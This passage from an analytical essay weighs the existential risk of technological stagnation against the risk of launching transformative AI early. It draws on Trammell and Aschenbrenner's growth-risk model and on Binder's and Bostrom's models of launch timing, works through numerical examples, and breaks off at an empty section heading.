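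| Chance of transformative AI by 2100 | Overall chance of stagnation, using Lifland's 25% | Overall chance of stagnation, using MacAskill's 52% |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 17% | 35% |
| 80% | 5% | 10% |
| 95% | 1% | 3% |
| 0%, because of deferral | 25% | 52% |

Faster progress in AI makes stagnation less likely if humanity goes ahead with transformative AI, but it also means that postponing it until 2100 would add more risk. With a 95% chance of transformative AI, the added risk is about 24 percentage points on Lifland's figures and 49 on MacAskill's, up from 20 and 17 in 2022. The added risk now depends almost entirely on what would happen without AI, which used to make little difference.

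The conditional estimates need revising for three reasons. First, AI now looks feasible, so if it is missing in 2100, the most likely explanations are a catastrophe or a decision to stop it. This makes forecasts for a world without AI more relevant to deferral than they were in 2022. Second, a freeze would leave researchers with tools that nobody had in 2022, which lowers the chance of stagnation for some decades. Third, newer forecasts have world population peaking as early as the 2050s, which raises the chance of stagnation. A falling population slows research and also directly reduces total output, so MacAskill's threshold becomes easier to cross even if technology advances as before.

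Lifland's calculation also assumes that transformative AI rules out stagnation, which is true almost by definition if "transformative" means an economic change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. But very capable AI might not have that effect. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, staff of AI companies, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. The average economist gave a 61% chance of moderate or rapid progress in AI by 2030. Yet the median respondent in every group expected the US economy to grow by only 2.5% a year, compared with the 1.7% that government agencies and private forecasters typically assume for the long run.

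Karger and colleagues also asked economists what would happen if AI surpassed people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The economists expected growth of about 3.5% a year in that case, which after 25 years would make the economy about 55% larger than growth of 1.7% would. That gain is large, but far below the explosive growth Davidson forecast. If these economists are right, very capable AI would protect less against stagnation than Lifland assumed, and deferring it would sacrifice less. Their answers varied much more for this scenario than for the future they actually expected. Most of the experts' disagreement about the long run came from different views of what capable AI would do to the economy, and less of it from different views of how quickly AI would improve.

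When MacAskill and Lifland estimated how long stagnation would last, both were thinking of a civilization that had run out of ways to speed up research. A civilization that halted AI in the late 2020s would know of a way, and could try to end its stagnation by lifting the ban. The expected length would then depend less on how often an inventive culture appears and more on how long governments kept the ban in force. It would also depend on whether anyone could still build advanced chips and train large models when the ban ended.

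## Why would a stagnant civilization be in danger?

A stagnant civilization is in danger only if it still faces serious hazards that further technology would have reduced. If nothing threatened it, it could stagnate for centuries without coming to harm.

### Hazard rate and cumulative risk

The hazard rate is the chance per year of an existential catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. Adding up the hazard rate over a period gives the cumulative risk, X, which fixes the chance of surviving the whole period:

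chance of survival = e^(−X)

At a hazard rate of 0.1% a year, cumulative risk is 0.1 after a century, which leaves about a 90% chance of survival, and 1 after a millennium, which leaves about 37%. When cumulative risk is small, it nearly equals the chance of a catastrophe, but it is not a probability and can exceed 1.

| Hazard rate per year | Chance of catastrophe in 20 years | In 100 years | In 1,000 years | In 10,000 years |
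|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.001% | 0.02% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

A civilization that cuts its hazard rate to a tenth can wait ten times as long for the same total risk.

### State risk and transition risk

State risk is danger that lasts as long as the world stays in a given condition. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example of an asteroid strike, which is more likely to happen by 2030 than by 2029. Transition risk comes from developing or deploying something new. The entry credits the distinction to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* attributes the term "step risk" to Bostrom and "transition risk" to Ord.

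Each year of waiting adds exposure to state risk but does not by itself increase transition risk, which may fall if people use the time to prepare. According to *Superintelligence 27*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, he judged the state risk of waiting in a world without advanced AI to be low compared with the transition risk from AI. Someone who agrees with him has much less reason to hurry than someone who thinks nuclear war or an engineered plague is likely within decades.

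The EA Forum entry also infers that most existential risk comes from transitions, because most of it is human-made. This doesn't follow, because human-made risks can also be state risks. The invention of nuclear weapons was a transition, but the arsenals have posed a state risk every year since. AI could also pose both kinds of risk if its arrival were dangerous and people could keep misusing it afterwards.

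### Natural hazards

Asteroids, supervolcanoes and natural pandemics threaten a stagnant civilization for as long as it lasts, but they very rarely destroy a species like ours. In 2019 Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used the survival formula to estimate an upper limit on natural extinction risk. At a risk of 1 in 87,000 a year, *Homo sapiens* would have had only a 10% chance of surviving its first 200,000 years, so the actual risk is unlikely to be much higher. The genus *Homo* has survived about ten times as long, which lowers the limit to about 1 in 870,000 a year.

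The lower limit is less secure, because every other species in the genus has died out. Even so, an annual rate of 1 in 870,000 means a 0.1% chance of extinction in 1,000 years and about 1% in 10,000. *Longtermists should worry about AI not being developed* argues that without advanced AI, humanity would stagnate forever and could not remove all natural existential risks. This risk is a reason not to stagnate for hundreds of thousands of years, but it hardly counts against a delay of a few centuries. Existing technology also helps reduce natural risks. In 2022, NASA changed the orbit of a small asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it.

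### War and engineered pandemics

Human-made hazards have no comparable record. About 80 years have passed since the first nuclear weapons, and by the same reasoning, that rules out only hazard rates above roughly 3% a year, so estimates depend on judgement.

In *The Precipice*, Ord estimated that over the next century engineered pandemics have about a 1 in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and nuclear war about 1 in 1,000. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100. The table converts their median answers to yearly rates and shows what would happen if those rates stayed constant.

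| Estimate | Nuclear war | Engineered pandemics | Both, per year | Both, over 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, next 100 years | 0.1% | 3.3% | 0.035% | 30% |
| Specialists, by 2100 | 0.55% | 1% | 0.02% | 18% |
| Superforecasters, by 2100 | 0.074% | 0.01% | 0.001% | 1% |

The highest yearly rate is about 30 times the lowest. Ord counts more than extinction as an existential catastrophe, but that explains only part of the gap. Even a millennium of stagnation would be fairly safe from these two hazards if the superforecasters' figures are right.

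Ord's figures for all human-made dangers other than AI come to about 9% a century, or 0.09% a year. More than a third of that is for unforeseen dangers. Many of these would presumably come from new technology, so a civilization that had stopped inventing would avoid some of them. His estimate for pandemics is also for a century in which biotechnology keeps improving, so the risk would probably be lower if biotechnology stopped advancing.

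AI may have raised the danger from pandemics. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked biosecurity specialists to estimate the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a team of top virologists at solving laboratory problems. Later tests indicated that a model had already reached that level. A freeze on AI would leave such models in use, so this danger would remain.

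Disasters far short of extinction are much more likely. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 4%, and specialists put it at 8%. If the risk stayed constant, the chance of at least one such war in 1,000 years would be 41% by the first estimate and 66% by the second. Humanity would probably survive one, but a society that was already short of researchers might take a very long time to recover.

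Disagreement about the hazard rate also affects the odds of survival over long periods. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.001% a year. Humanity's chance of surviving 10,000 years is then about 45%, because at the lower rate it would survive that long about nine times out of ten. Using the average rate of about 0.05% instead would give a chance of less than 1%, which exaggerates the danger of a very long stagnation.

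### Technology levels that cannot last

A civilization can also endanger itself by using up a resource it needs. According to A Happier World's summary of MacAskill's argument, if technology had stayed at its 1920s level forever, civilization would have run out of fossil fuels and collapsed. Avoiding every war would not have prevented this.

The collapse might not have come for a long time. The world mined roughly 1.5 billion tonnes of coal a year in the late 1920s, and today's proven reserves are about a trillion tonnes, enough for some 700 years at that rate. Miners with 1920s equipment could not have reached all of it, and a growing population would have burned it faster. The carbon dioxide would have warmed the climate long before the coal ran out. People already had dams and windmills, so a smaller or poorer society might have survived on those.

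The example applies less well to a civilization that stops advancing in the 2020s, because it would have solar panels, batteries and nuclear reactors. It could replace fossil fuels without a major invention, although it would have to build the equipment and recycle scarce materials. Bacteria are a harder problem. They evolve resistance to antibiotics, so a society that stopped developing new ones would gradually lose the protection of those it had. Crop pests adapt to pesticides in the same way, so agriculture needs some continuing research just to maintain its yields. These losses would make life worse, but they probably wouldn't cause extinction.

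### How speed changes the total risk

*Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), by the economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, makes the most detailed mathematical case against stagnation. It begins with a world in which the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology. Some inventions raise the hazard rate, as engineered pathogens might, and others lower it, as vaccines might.

Let δ(A) be the hazard rate at technology level A. Cumulative risk is the total of the hazard rate over time, but one can also add it up over levels of technology:

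X = ∫ δ(A) dt = ∫ δ(A) ÷ (dA/dt) dA

Here dA/dt is the speed of technological progress. The second integral sums the danger at each level divided by the speed at which civilization passes through it. If progress is twice as fast, civilization spends half as long at each level and faces half the risk there.

In a hypothetical example of this effect, civilization has to pass through three stages before it reaches a level of technology at which the hazard is negligible.

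| Stage | Hazard rate per year | Cumulative risk at 50 years per stage | Cumulative risk at 25 years per stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 2 | 0.3% | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| 3 | 0.05% | 0.025 | 0.0125 |
| Total | | 0.225 | 0.1125 |

Doubling the speed lowers the total chance of a catastrophe from about 20% to 11%. But it raises the chance in the first 50 years from 5% to nearly 10%, because civilization reaches the dangerous second stage sooner. In slides presented in January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner suggest that this could create an "illusion of risky growth". People who see the hazard rate rising may conclude that progress is reducing humanity's chances of survival, when it is shortening the dangerous period.

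Suppose that civilization stops at the first stage forever. Its hazard rate stays at 0.1%, the lowest it has yet experienced, but the cumulative risk grows without limit. After 225 years, the total exceeds what it would have been for the whole journey at the original speed. The chance of surviving forever is zero at any constant hazard rate above zero, although civilization could last hundreds of thousands of years if the rate were very small.

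Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this by imagining a disaster that returns the world to how it was in 1924. The hazard rate might fall at first, but people would then have to live through the past century's nuclear standoffs and other dangers again. If this happened often enough, it would eventually end in catastrophe.

A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* objected that speeding up might be a mistake if risk is low now and a high enough peak lies ahead. In this simple model, the height of the peak doesn't matter if civilization will have to cross it anyway, unless people could stay below it for a long time or, as advocates of deferral usually hope, use the wait to lower it.

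### How wealth could buy safety

The simple model does not explain why advanced technology should ever become safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a government that can give up consumption in exchange for safety. Let x be the share of possible consumption that people actually enjoy. They give up the rest by paying for measures such as pandemic detection, or by banning profitable but dangerous processes. The hazard rate is then:

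hazard rate = d × A^a × x^b

The constant d sets the scale. The exponent a describes how much new technology raises the danger if policy stays the same, and b describes how much a sacrifice lowers it. In the main example, a is 1 and b is 2. If technology doubles and x does not change, the hazard rate doubles. If the government also halves x, people consume as much as before and the hazard rate falls by half, because 2 × (½)² is ½.

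Poor societies have little reason to make this sacrifice, because extra consumption is worth a lot to them and the future they would be protecting is less comfortable. As people get richer, they value further consumption less and staying alive more, so the best policy is to accept rising danger at first and then spend more and more to reduce it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the resulting rise and fall in risk an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the theory that pollution grows and then shrinks as countries become richer. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), standard economic models predict such a shift towards safety, and the data seem to fit them.

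Whether the shift is strong enough depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, doubling someone's income adds the same amount of wellbeing whether they are rich or poor. If it is above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before. In this model, civilization has a chance of surviving forever only if γ is above 1. Otherwise people continue to value extra consumption too highly for the hazard to fall fast enough. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, in line with several economic studies.

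Their simulation starts in 1949, with the prospect of nuclear war between superpowers. They set the hazard rate in 2024 at 0.1%, the figure the economist Nicholas Stern assumed in his 2007 review of climate policy. The rate begins to fall around 2049, and the chance of surviving indefinitely from 2024 onward is about 65%. If technology suddenly jumped ten years ahead, that chance would rise by 0.7 percentage points.

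The same simulation gives a rough estimate of the harm from temporary stagnation. If technology stopped at its 2024 level for ten years and then continued as before, the extra exposure would lower the chance of survival from 65% to about 64%. Stopping for a century would lower it to 59%, and for a millennium to 24%. These results all depend on the 0.1% figure, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose rather than estimated.

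The sacrifices in the simulation are also very large. Once they begin, the optimal share of potential consumption that people keep falls by at least 1.2% a year. After a century, people would be giving up at least 70% of what they could consume, although they would eventually grow richer by about 0.8% a year. For comparison, the world spends about 2.5% of its output on the military. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Ord's estimate that in 2020 the world spent only about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk. They think this greatly understates the effort, partly because regulations also reduce people's consumption.

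### When progress continues too slowly

In this model, catastrophe can become certain even if progress continues, because the hazard rate must fall quickly enough to keep cumulative risk finite. With the simulation's values, this requires technology to grow faster than the fifth power of time. Exponential growth easily meets that condition, but the slow growth from a constant number of researchers may not.

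The idea production function implies that a constant research effort eventually raises technology in proportion to the cube root of time if β (how quickly ideas get harder to find) is 3, and to the square of time if β is 0.5. Both are far slower than the fifth power of time, the threshold for avoiding certain catastrophe. A shrinking population would be worse, since technology would approach a ceiling and the hazard rate would stop falling. Combining the two models therefore strengthens the case against depending permanently on human researchers. But the threshold follows from illustrative values, and the catastrophe could be many thousands of years away.

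In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an earlier version from 2020 that he wrote alone, Aschenbrenner concluded that even short stagnation could substantially curtail humanity's future. He also found that catastrophe might be unavoidable if danger grows quickly with the size of the economy and research has steeply diminishing returns. A commenter discussing this version pointed out that its graphs covered hundreds of years, and that one appeared to show faster growth raising the risk of extinction over the first 100 years.

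### Safety that improves with time

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which faster progress is harmful. Suppose people become better at managing dangerous technology simply because time passes, perhaps as treaties mature and governments learn to trust one another. They set the hazard rate at A ÷ (1 + t)², where A is the level of technology and t is time. Cumulative risk is finite if A grows more slowly than t, but if A grows faster, the risk is infinite and survival is impossible.

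Stagnation is the safest choice in this example. If A stays at 1 forever, cumulative risk is 1 and the chance of survival is 37%. If A grows with the square root of time, cumulative risk is 2 and the chance of survival falls to 14%. The conclusion that stagnation makes disaster certain therefore depends on the assumption that a civilization with constant technology can't keep becoming safer.

### When the danger comes from discovery

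Transition risk, by contrast, doesn't depend on speed if each new invention carries a fixed chance of disaster, because making the same inventions sooner leaves the total risk unchanged. Jones uses this assumption in a model that he compares to Russian roulette. The only way to avoid the danger is to stop inventing before the riskiest discoveries. If all risk is of this kind, permanent stagnation is perfectly safe.

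Faster progress raises transition risk if running several dangerous experiments at once is more dangerous than running them one after another, for instance because regulators can't keep up. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that good policy can sometimes reverse this effect, since one safety measure may cover many experiments. For example, monitoring sewage for new pathogens protects against every laboratory in a city, whereas each laboratory has to buy its own protective equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their model is not a thorough study of transition risk.

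In the December 2025 revision of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the speed of progress that minimizes cumulative risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter article, there may also be an upper limit, because faster growth reduces exposure to state risk but can raise transition risk. The best speed balances the two.

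A calculation with invented numbers illustrates the tradeoff between state risk and transition risk. Suppose civilization must make a fixed amount of progress to become safe, and faces a state risk of 0.1% a year until then. Suppose also that the yearly transition risk from new discoveries rises with the square of the speed of progress, and adds up to 0.1 if the progress takes 100 years.

| Years taken to reach safety | Cumulative state risk | Cumulative transition risk | Chance of catastrophe |
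|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 41% |
| 50 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 22% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 18% |
| 200 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 22% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.01 | 64% |

The best pace here is 100 years. If state risk were only 0.01% a year, the best pace would be about 316 years. The 2025 result is therefore compatible with slower progress when the present world is fairly safe, but not with stopping forever while any state risk remains.

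### Will the danger ever pass?

The case against stagnation depends on humanity being in a "time of perils", a temporary period of unusually high risk that will later fall. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that anyone has shown this. *High Risk, Low Reward* argues that people who believe existential risk is high can't also assume an enormous future unless they can explain why the risk will drop. At a constant risk of one in six per century, humanity would last only about six more centuries on average. Riley Harris's summary of the paper describes a race between the accumulating risk and any improvement in the value of each century.

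Thorstad also criticizes the claim that wealth will bring safety. In Aschenbrenner's 2020 model, danger came from how much people produced and consumed, so a rich society could reduce it by consuming less. Thorstad replies that the gravest risks plausibly come from technology rather than consumption. For example, buying fewer cars would not make it harder to design a virus.

A defender of the model replies in *Existential risk and growth deep dive 3* that knowledge does harm only when people use it. A civilization could know how to build nuclear weapons and never build any. This reply works better for weapons that need large factories than for a pathogen that a small group could make from published instructions. Trammell and Aschenbrenner changed the model so that technology raises the hazard directly, and they believe it now withstands Thorstad's criticism. The model's conclusion about safety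 still depends on their assumption that sacrifices can reduce the hazard faster than new technology raises it.

If there is no time of perils, progress cannot prevent an eventual catastrophe and might bring it forward. At a constant hazard rate of 0.1% a year, a stagnant civilization would last 1,000 years on average. If further progress permanently raised the rate to 0.5%, the average would be 200 years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that faster progress can shorten civilization's life expectancy in such cases.

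The choice between permanent stagnation and progress depends on how much weight people give to the very distant future. A civilization has a chance of surviving forever only if it keeps progressing and advanced technology might become safe. Someone who cares mostly about the next few centuries could reasonably prefer stagnation if its hazard rate is low. Unlike permanent stagnation, a temporary delay keeps the chance of reaching safety later.

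### Rivalry between states

Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, objects that fear of rivals creates more danger than poverty does. In a comment quoted in the 2019–2020 discussion of Aschenbrenner's paper, he argues that the model treats the world as if it decided collectively how much danger to accept. Such a world would have no nuclear arsenals, because humanity as a whole gains nothing by threatening itself. Real governments build weapons because they fear that other governments will defeat them, and they would still fear this if everyone were much richer.

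Even without an enemy, a government has too little reason to pay for safety. Like one of Olson's interest groups, it would pay the whole cost of its own measures and receive only a small share of the benefit. Andrew Leigh, an Australian minister, argues in a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026) that governments underinvest in safety because it is a global public good and many of its benefits go to future generations.

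Other economists have reached similar conclusions about AI. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) considers how a lack of coordination could prevent the expected fall in existential risk. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that market structure and institutions affect how developers balance speed against safety, so the danger depends on them as well as on the technology itself.

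Shulman's objection weakens the claim that growth will bring safety, but it does not show that stagnation is safe. Frightened rivals would keep their weapons if progress halted, and slow growth could make their disputes over resources worse. His objection suggests, though, that an agreement between the major powers could reduce the danger more than decades of economic growth would.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could overturn their result, but in their model slower progress would lower cumulative risk only if policy failed severely and for a long time. They note that Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley consider present policy far from optimal, even for a government that cares little about the distant future.

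### Delaying one dangerous technology

2PM presents Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper as a refutation of calls for a technological pause, but their simple result is about changing the speed of all technologies together. They write that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may reduce risk more than any change in the overall pace.

The order in which technologies arrive can matter even if the total amount of progress stays the same. Suppose a new method of making pathogens adds 0.2 percentage points to annual risk until a matching defence exists. If the method arrives ten years before the defence, it adds about 2 percentage points to cumulative risk, which governments could avoid by delaying the method until the defence is ready.

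Their model includes bans, since a lower x can mean forbidding a risky production process. A ban on deploying an unsafe AI system would be such a ban, and the authors say their argument gives no reason to oppose regulation of dangerous technology. A halt to AI research is harder to classify, because it might also slow other fields.

The argument therefore counts against an AI halt only as far as the halt slows progress that would have made people safer. A ban that withdrew existing AI would resemble the model's general slowdown more than a freeze would, but even a freeze would leave people less safe if AI would have become the main source of defences against pandemics and war.

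### Safety without new technology

A society can become safer by using what it already has. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has about 12,000 today, mainly because the Cold War ended and the United States and Russia agreed to reduce their arsenals. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed biosecurity specialists, who thought that safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders could lower the yearly risk of a major human-caused epidemic from 1.5% back to 0.4%. Companies could screen the orders with existing software.

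If such improvements continued, even permanent stagnation would be survivable. If the annual hazard rate started at 0.1% and halved every 50 years, the chance of a catastrophe over all future time would be about 7%. But governments would have to keep finding improvements. If the rate fell to 0.01% and stayed there, the chance of a catastrophe in the following 10,000 years would be 63%.

Political improvements are also easier to lose than inventions, since people rarely forget how to make something like a vaccine. A new government can abandon an agreement in a day, and agreements can also expire, as New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, did in February 2026.

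A civilization that stopped inventing would still change as existing technologies spread. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and others could build them with methods from the 1940s. Genetic engineering could become common in places with weak supervision, even if its best techniques never improved. According to *Safe Stasis Fallacy*, many discussions of technological risk wrongly assume that society would stay the same if technology did. However, according to the essay, standing still is not always more dangerous than progress, and people have to compare the risks in each case.

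### Would decline reduce the danger?

Decline could reduce some hazards that stagnation would preserve. A smaller population would emit less greenhouse gas and include fewer people capable of engineering a virus. A poorer country might struggle to maintain a nuclear arsenal. Many modern warheads use tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, and half of any supply decays in about 12 years. If a country lost its ability to make more, those warheads would eventually stop working as designed.

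The decline itself could be more dangerous than its end point. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, its nuclear weapons were spread across four new countries, and the United States paid to help secure and dismantle them. No rich outsider could help if every country declined at once. Governments with shrinking economies might also fight over what remained.

A complete return to preindustrial life would remove most human-made hazards, leaving mainly natural ones, which are extremely rare. But if that return were permanent, it would be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense. If people recovered, they would have to pass through the dangerous levels of technology again.

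## How long a delay could be worth its risks?

If all future people count equally, even an enormous delay can be worth a small gain in safety. Bostrom (2003) reached this conclusion in *Astronomical Waste* by estimating how many potential lives a delay would lose. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains roughly 10^13 stars. If 10 billion people could live around each star, every second of delay in settling the supercluster would lose more than 10 trillion potential lives.

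Bostrom concluded that this argument favors caution over haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny fraction of the possible future, while extinction loses all of it. If the settled future would last a billion years, starting 10 million years late would lose 1% of its value, about the same loss as a rise of one percentage point in the chance that it never happens. He therefore claimed that reducing existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

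The comparison assumes that waiting is safe. At a hazard rate of 0.1% a year, the risk of waiting would cancel a gain of one percentage point after about 10 years, and at 0.01% after about 100 years. Even if only natural hazards remained, at the upper limit of 1 in 870,000 a year, the risk would cancel the gain after roughly 8,700 years. For a 10-million-year delay to be worth the same gain, the hazard rate would have to be below one in a billion a year.

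### Barnett's four assumptions

Matthew Barnett, in his case against an indefinite AI pause, identified four assumptions behind the 10-million-year figure. The first is that two galaxies full of people are twice as good as one. The second is that replacing everyone now alive with equally happy strangers carries no significant moral cost. The third is that people should give the distant future the same weight as the present. The fourth is that a delay does not change how good the eventual civilization is.

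Bostrom wrote that his conclusion could hold even with some discounting of the future. The discount rate would have to be small, though, because it affects the sum in the same way as a hazard rate. At a discount rate of 0.1% a year, one percentage point of safety is again worth a delay of only about 10 years.

Barnett thought the assumption about quality was especially weak. People who worry about AI often say that human values are fragile, so that a small error in specifying them could ruin the future. If they are that fragile, a million years of cultural and biological change could ruin them too. A 1% fall in the value of the eventual civilization would cancel the one-point gain in safety.

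The change could also be for the better, as MacAskill hopes it would be during a long reflection. Nobody can estimate its size or direction over such a period. Bostrom's argument shows that lost time matters little to someone who counts all future people equally, but how long a delay is sensible depends on the other drawbacks of waiting.

### When the danger of waiting equals the gain

D. Binder's 2021 timing model, which Bostrom calls minimalist, includes one of those costs. Humanity faces a constant hazard rate h until it launches superintelligence. The launch causes an existential catastrophe with probability P, which falls as safety research advances. If the launch goes well, the background hazard ends permanently.

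Suppose the launch risk starts at P₀ and falls at a steady rate k, so that after t years it is:

P = P₀ × e^(−kt)

To reach safety, humanity has to survive the wait and then the launch:

chance of success = e^(−ht) × (1 − P)

Waiting slightly longer multiplies the first factor by a little less and the second by a little more. The first shrinks at the rate h. The second grows at the rate kP ÷ (1 − P), because P is falling at the rate kP. The chance of success is greatest when the two rates are equal:

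h = kP ÷ (1 − P), which gives P = h ÷ (h + k)

Humanity should wait while the launch risk is above this level and launch once the risk has fallen to it. The starting risk P₀ affects how long the wait takes but not how much risk to accept at the end.

The table assumes that the launch risk starts at 20% and falls by 5% a year. Launching immediately would give an 80% chance of success.

| Hazard rate per year while waiting | Best time to launch | Launch risk at that time | Chance of success | Longest delay that is no worse than launching immediately |
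|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 92 years | 0.2% | 98.9% | about 2,200 years |
| 0.1% | 46 years | 2.0% | 93.6% | about 220 years |
| 0.5% | 16 years | 9.1% | 84.0% | about 39 years |
| 1% | 4 years | 16.7% | 80.4% | about 8 years |

If the annual risk is 0.1%, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner assumed for 2024, a delay of several decades is clearly worthwhile, and a delay of two centuries is about as bad as none. Ord's estimates for human-made dangers other than AI give almost the same rate. With the superforecasters' much lower estimates for nuclear war and engineered pandemics, the best delay would be longer than a century.

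All this depends on the launch ending the other dangers. If nuclear war remained just as likely after a successful launch, waiting would add no risk in this model, since people would face that danger either way. The case for launching early therefore depends on how likely superintelligence is to make the world safer.

Binder also noticed that a government or company might accept more danger than is best for humanity. A state that fears destruction by a rival has its own hazard rate, which could be 1% a year when humanity's is 0.1%. With k at 5%, it would launch at a risk of 17%, though the best level for humanity is 2%. Better safety techniques can then do harm. If they cut the launch risk from 25% to 15%, the state would launch at once instead of waiting.

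### What stagnation does to the best delay

The forces that slow technology in general could also slow safety research. The next table varies how fast the launch risk falls, while keeping the hazard rate at 0.1% and the starting risk at 20%.

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Best time to launch | Launch risk at that time | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 46 years | 2.0% | 93.6% |
| 2% | 72 years | 4.8% | 88.6% |
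| 1% | 79 years | 9.1% | 84.0% |
| 0.5% | 36 years | 16.7% | 80.3% |
| 0.4% or less | immediately | 20% | 80% |

A moderate slowdown in research makes the best delay longer because the work takes more time, while a severe slowdown makes it shorter because waiting achieves so little. In both cases, humanity ends up less safe than with faster research.

Progress could also stop partway. If the launch risk falls by 5% a year for 20 years and then stays at 7.4%, the best time to launch is year 20, with a 91% chance of success. A government that kept waiting for further progress would lose about 0.1% of that chance every year. After about 147 years it would have done better to launch at the start.

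General stagnation might not slow safety research much at first, because the field is small and a country with fewer scientists each year could still move thousands of them into it. But a halt could slow it by denying researchers the more capable systems whose behaviour they need to understand. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would have to allow safety work while banning research that makes AI stronger, but the same experiment can advance both.

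Binder's formula also assumes that somebody launches on the chosen date. If a halt might become permanent, the chance of success has to be multiplied by the chance that the halt ends. The 46-year delay in the first table raises the chance of success from 80% to 93.6%, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of a permanent halt is below about 14.5%. In the more dangerous world, with a hazard rate of 0.5%, waiting gains much less and the limit is about 5%.

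### Counting only people now alive

Bostrom noted in his 2003 paper that the argument changes if only existing people count. They benefit only if they live until the technology arrives, so they have to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age first. In his 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence, he quantifies this tradeoff.

It starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Bostrom takes the average person alive today to have about 40 years left. He supposes that superintelligence would discover how to keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. People of about that age in rich countries have roughly a 0.07% chance of dying each year, and at that rate a person would live another 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when:

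(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

The condition holds for any risk below about 97%, but this threshold depends on how much life superintelligence would add. If it added only 20 years, for a total of 60, the threshold would be 33%.

The timing version resembles Binder's, with ordinary deaths in place of existential catastrophe. A remaining life of 40 years corresponds to a death rate of 2.5% a year, which is 25 times the 0.1% hazard rate in the earlier example. Let m₀ be the death rate before launch, m₁ the rate afterwards, and k the rate at which launch risk falls. The best time to launch is:

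t = (1 ÷ k) × ln[P₀ × (m₀ + k) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch immediately. The table shows some of the paper's results.

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14 years | 31 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years | 16 years |
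| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

The paper prints 14.3 years where the table has 31. A reader pointed out the misprint, and the formula confirms it. Delays are longest when the starting risk is very high and safety research is slow but not hopeless. In the example with a starting risk of 20% that falls by 5% a year, this formula gives no delay for existing people, whereas Binder's gives 46 years.

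Bostrom then discounts the value of future years by 3% a year. With that discount, a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year justifies waiting 29 years instead of launching now, because most of the 1,400 years lie far ahead and lose much of their value. If life after the launch would also be twice as good as life before it, launching now is again the best choice. He also finds that aversion to gambling with one's life lengthens most delays a little.

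### Move fast, then pause

The timing of a pause matters as well as its length. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have built a system capable of becoming superintelligent but before they deploy it widely. At that stage they could test the actual system and use it to help with the research. His advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach that stage quickly and then deploy slowly.

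In one of his scenarios, such a system exists today. The launch risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% for the next year, 5% for the five years after that, and 2% from then on. If the starting risk is 20% or 50%, the best pause lasts 1.3 years, until the fast progress ends. If it is 80% or more, the best pause lasts 6.3 years.

Those pauses would still leave a large risk. After 1.3 years, a 50% risk of extinction would have fallen only to about 26%. People who take future generations into account would be unlikely to accept that risk to avoid waiting a few more years.

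The advice also assumes that the developers can pause when the time comes. A leading company with a rival a few months behind it cannot pause for 1.3 years without an agreement, and racing to build the system first makes an agreement harder to reach. If AI can replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, as the AI Futures Project expects, little time is left to arrange the pause.

A breakthrough in medicine would lengthen the best delay for existing people, because fewer of them would die while they waited. In the scenario above with an 80% starting risk, Bostrom finds that the best pause grows to 18 years if the death rate immediately drops to that of healthy 20-year-olds, and to 34 years if people also discount the future less. General stagnation would make such a breakthrough less likely and so strengthen the case for launching early, but that case would be weaker if a halt left medical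 research unharmed.

### How many people die during a short delay

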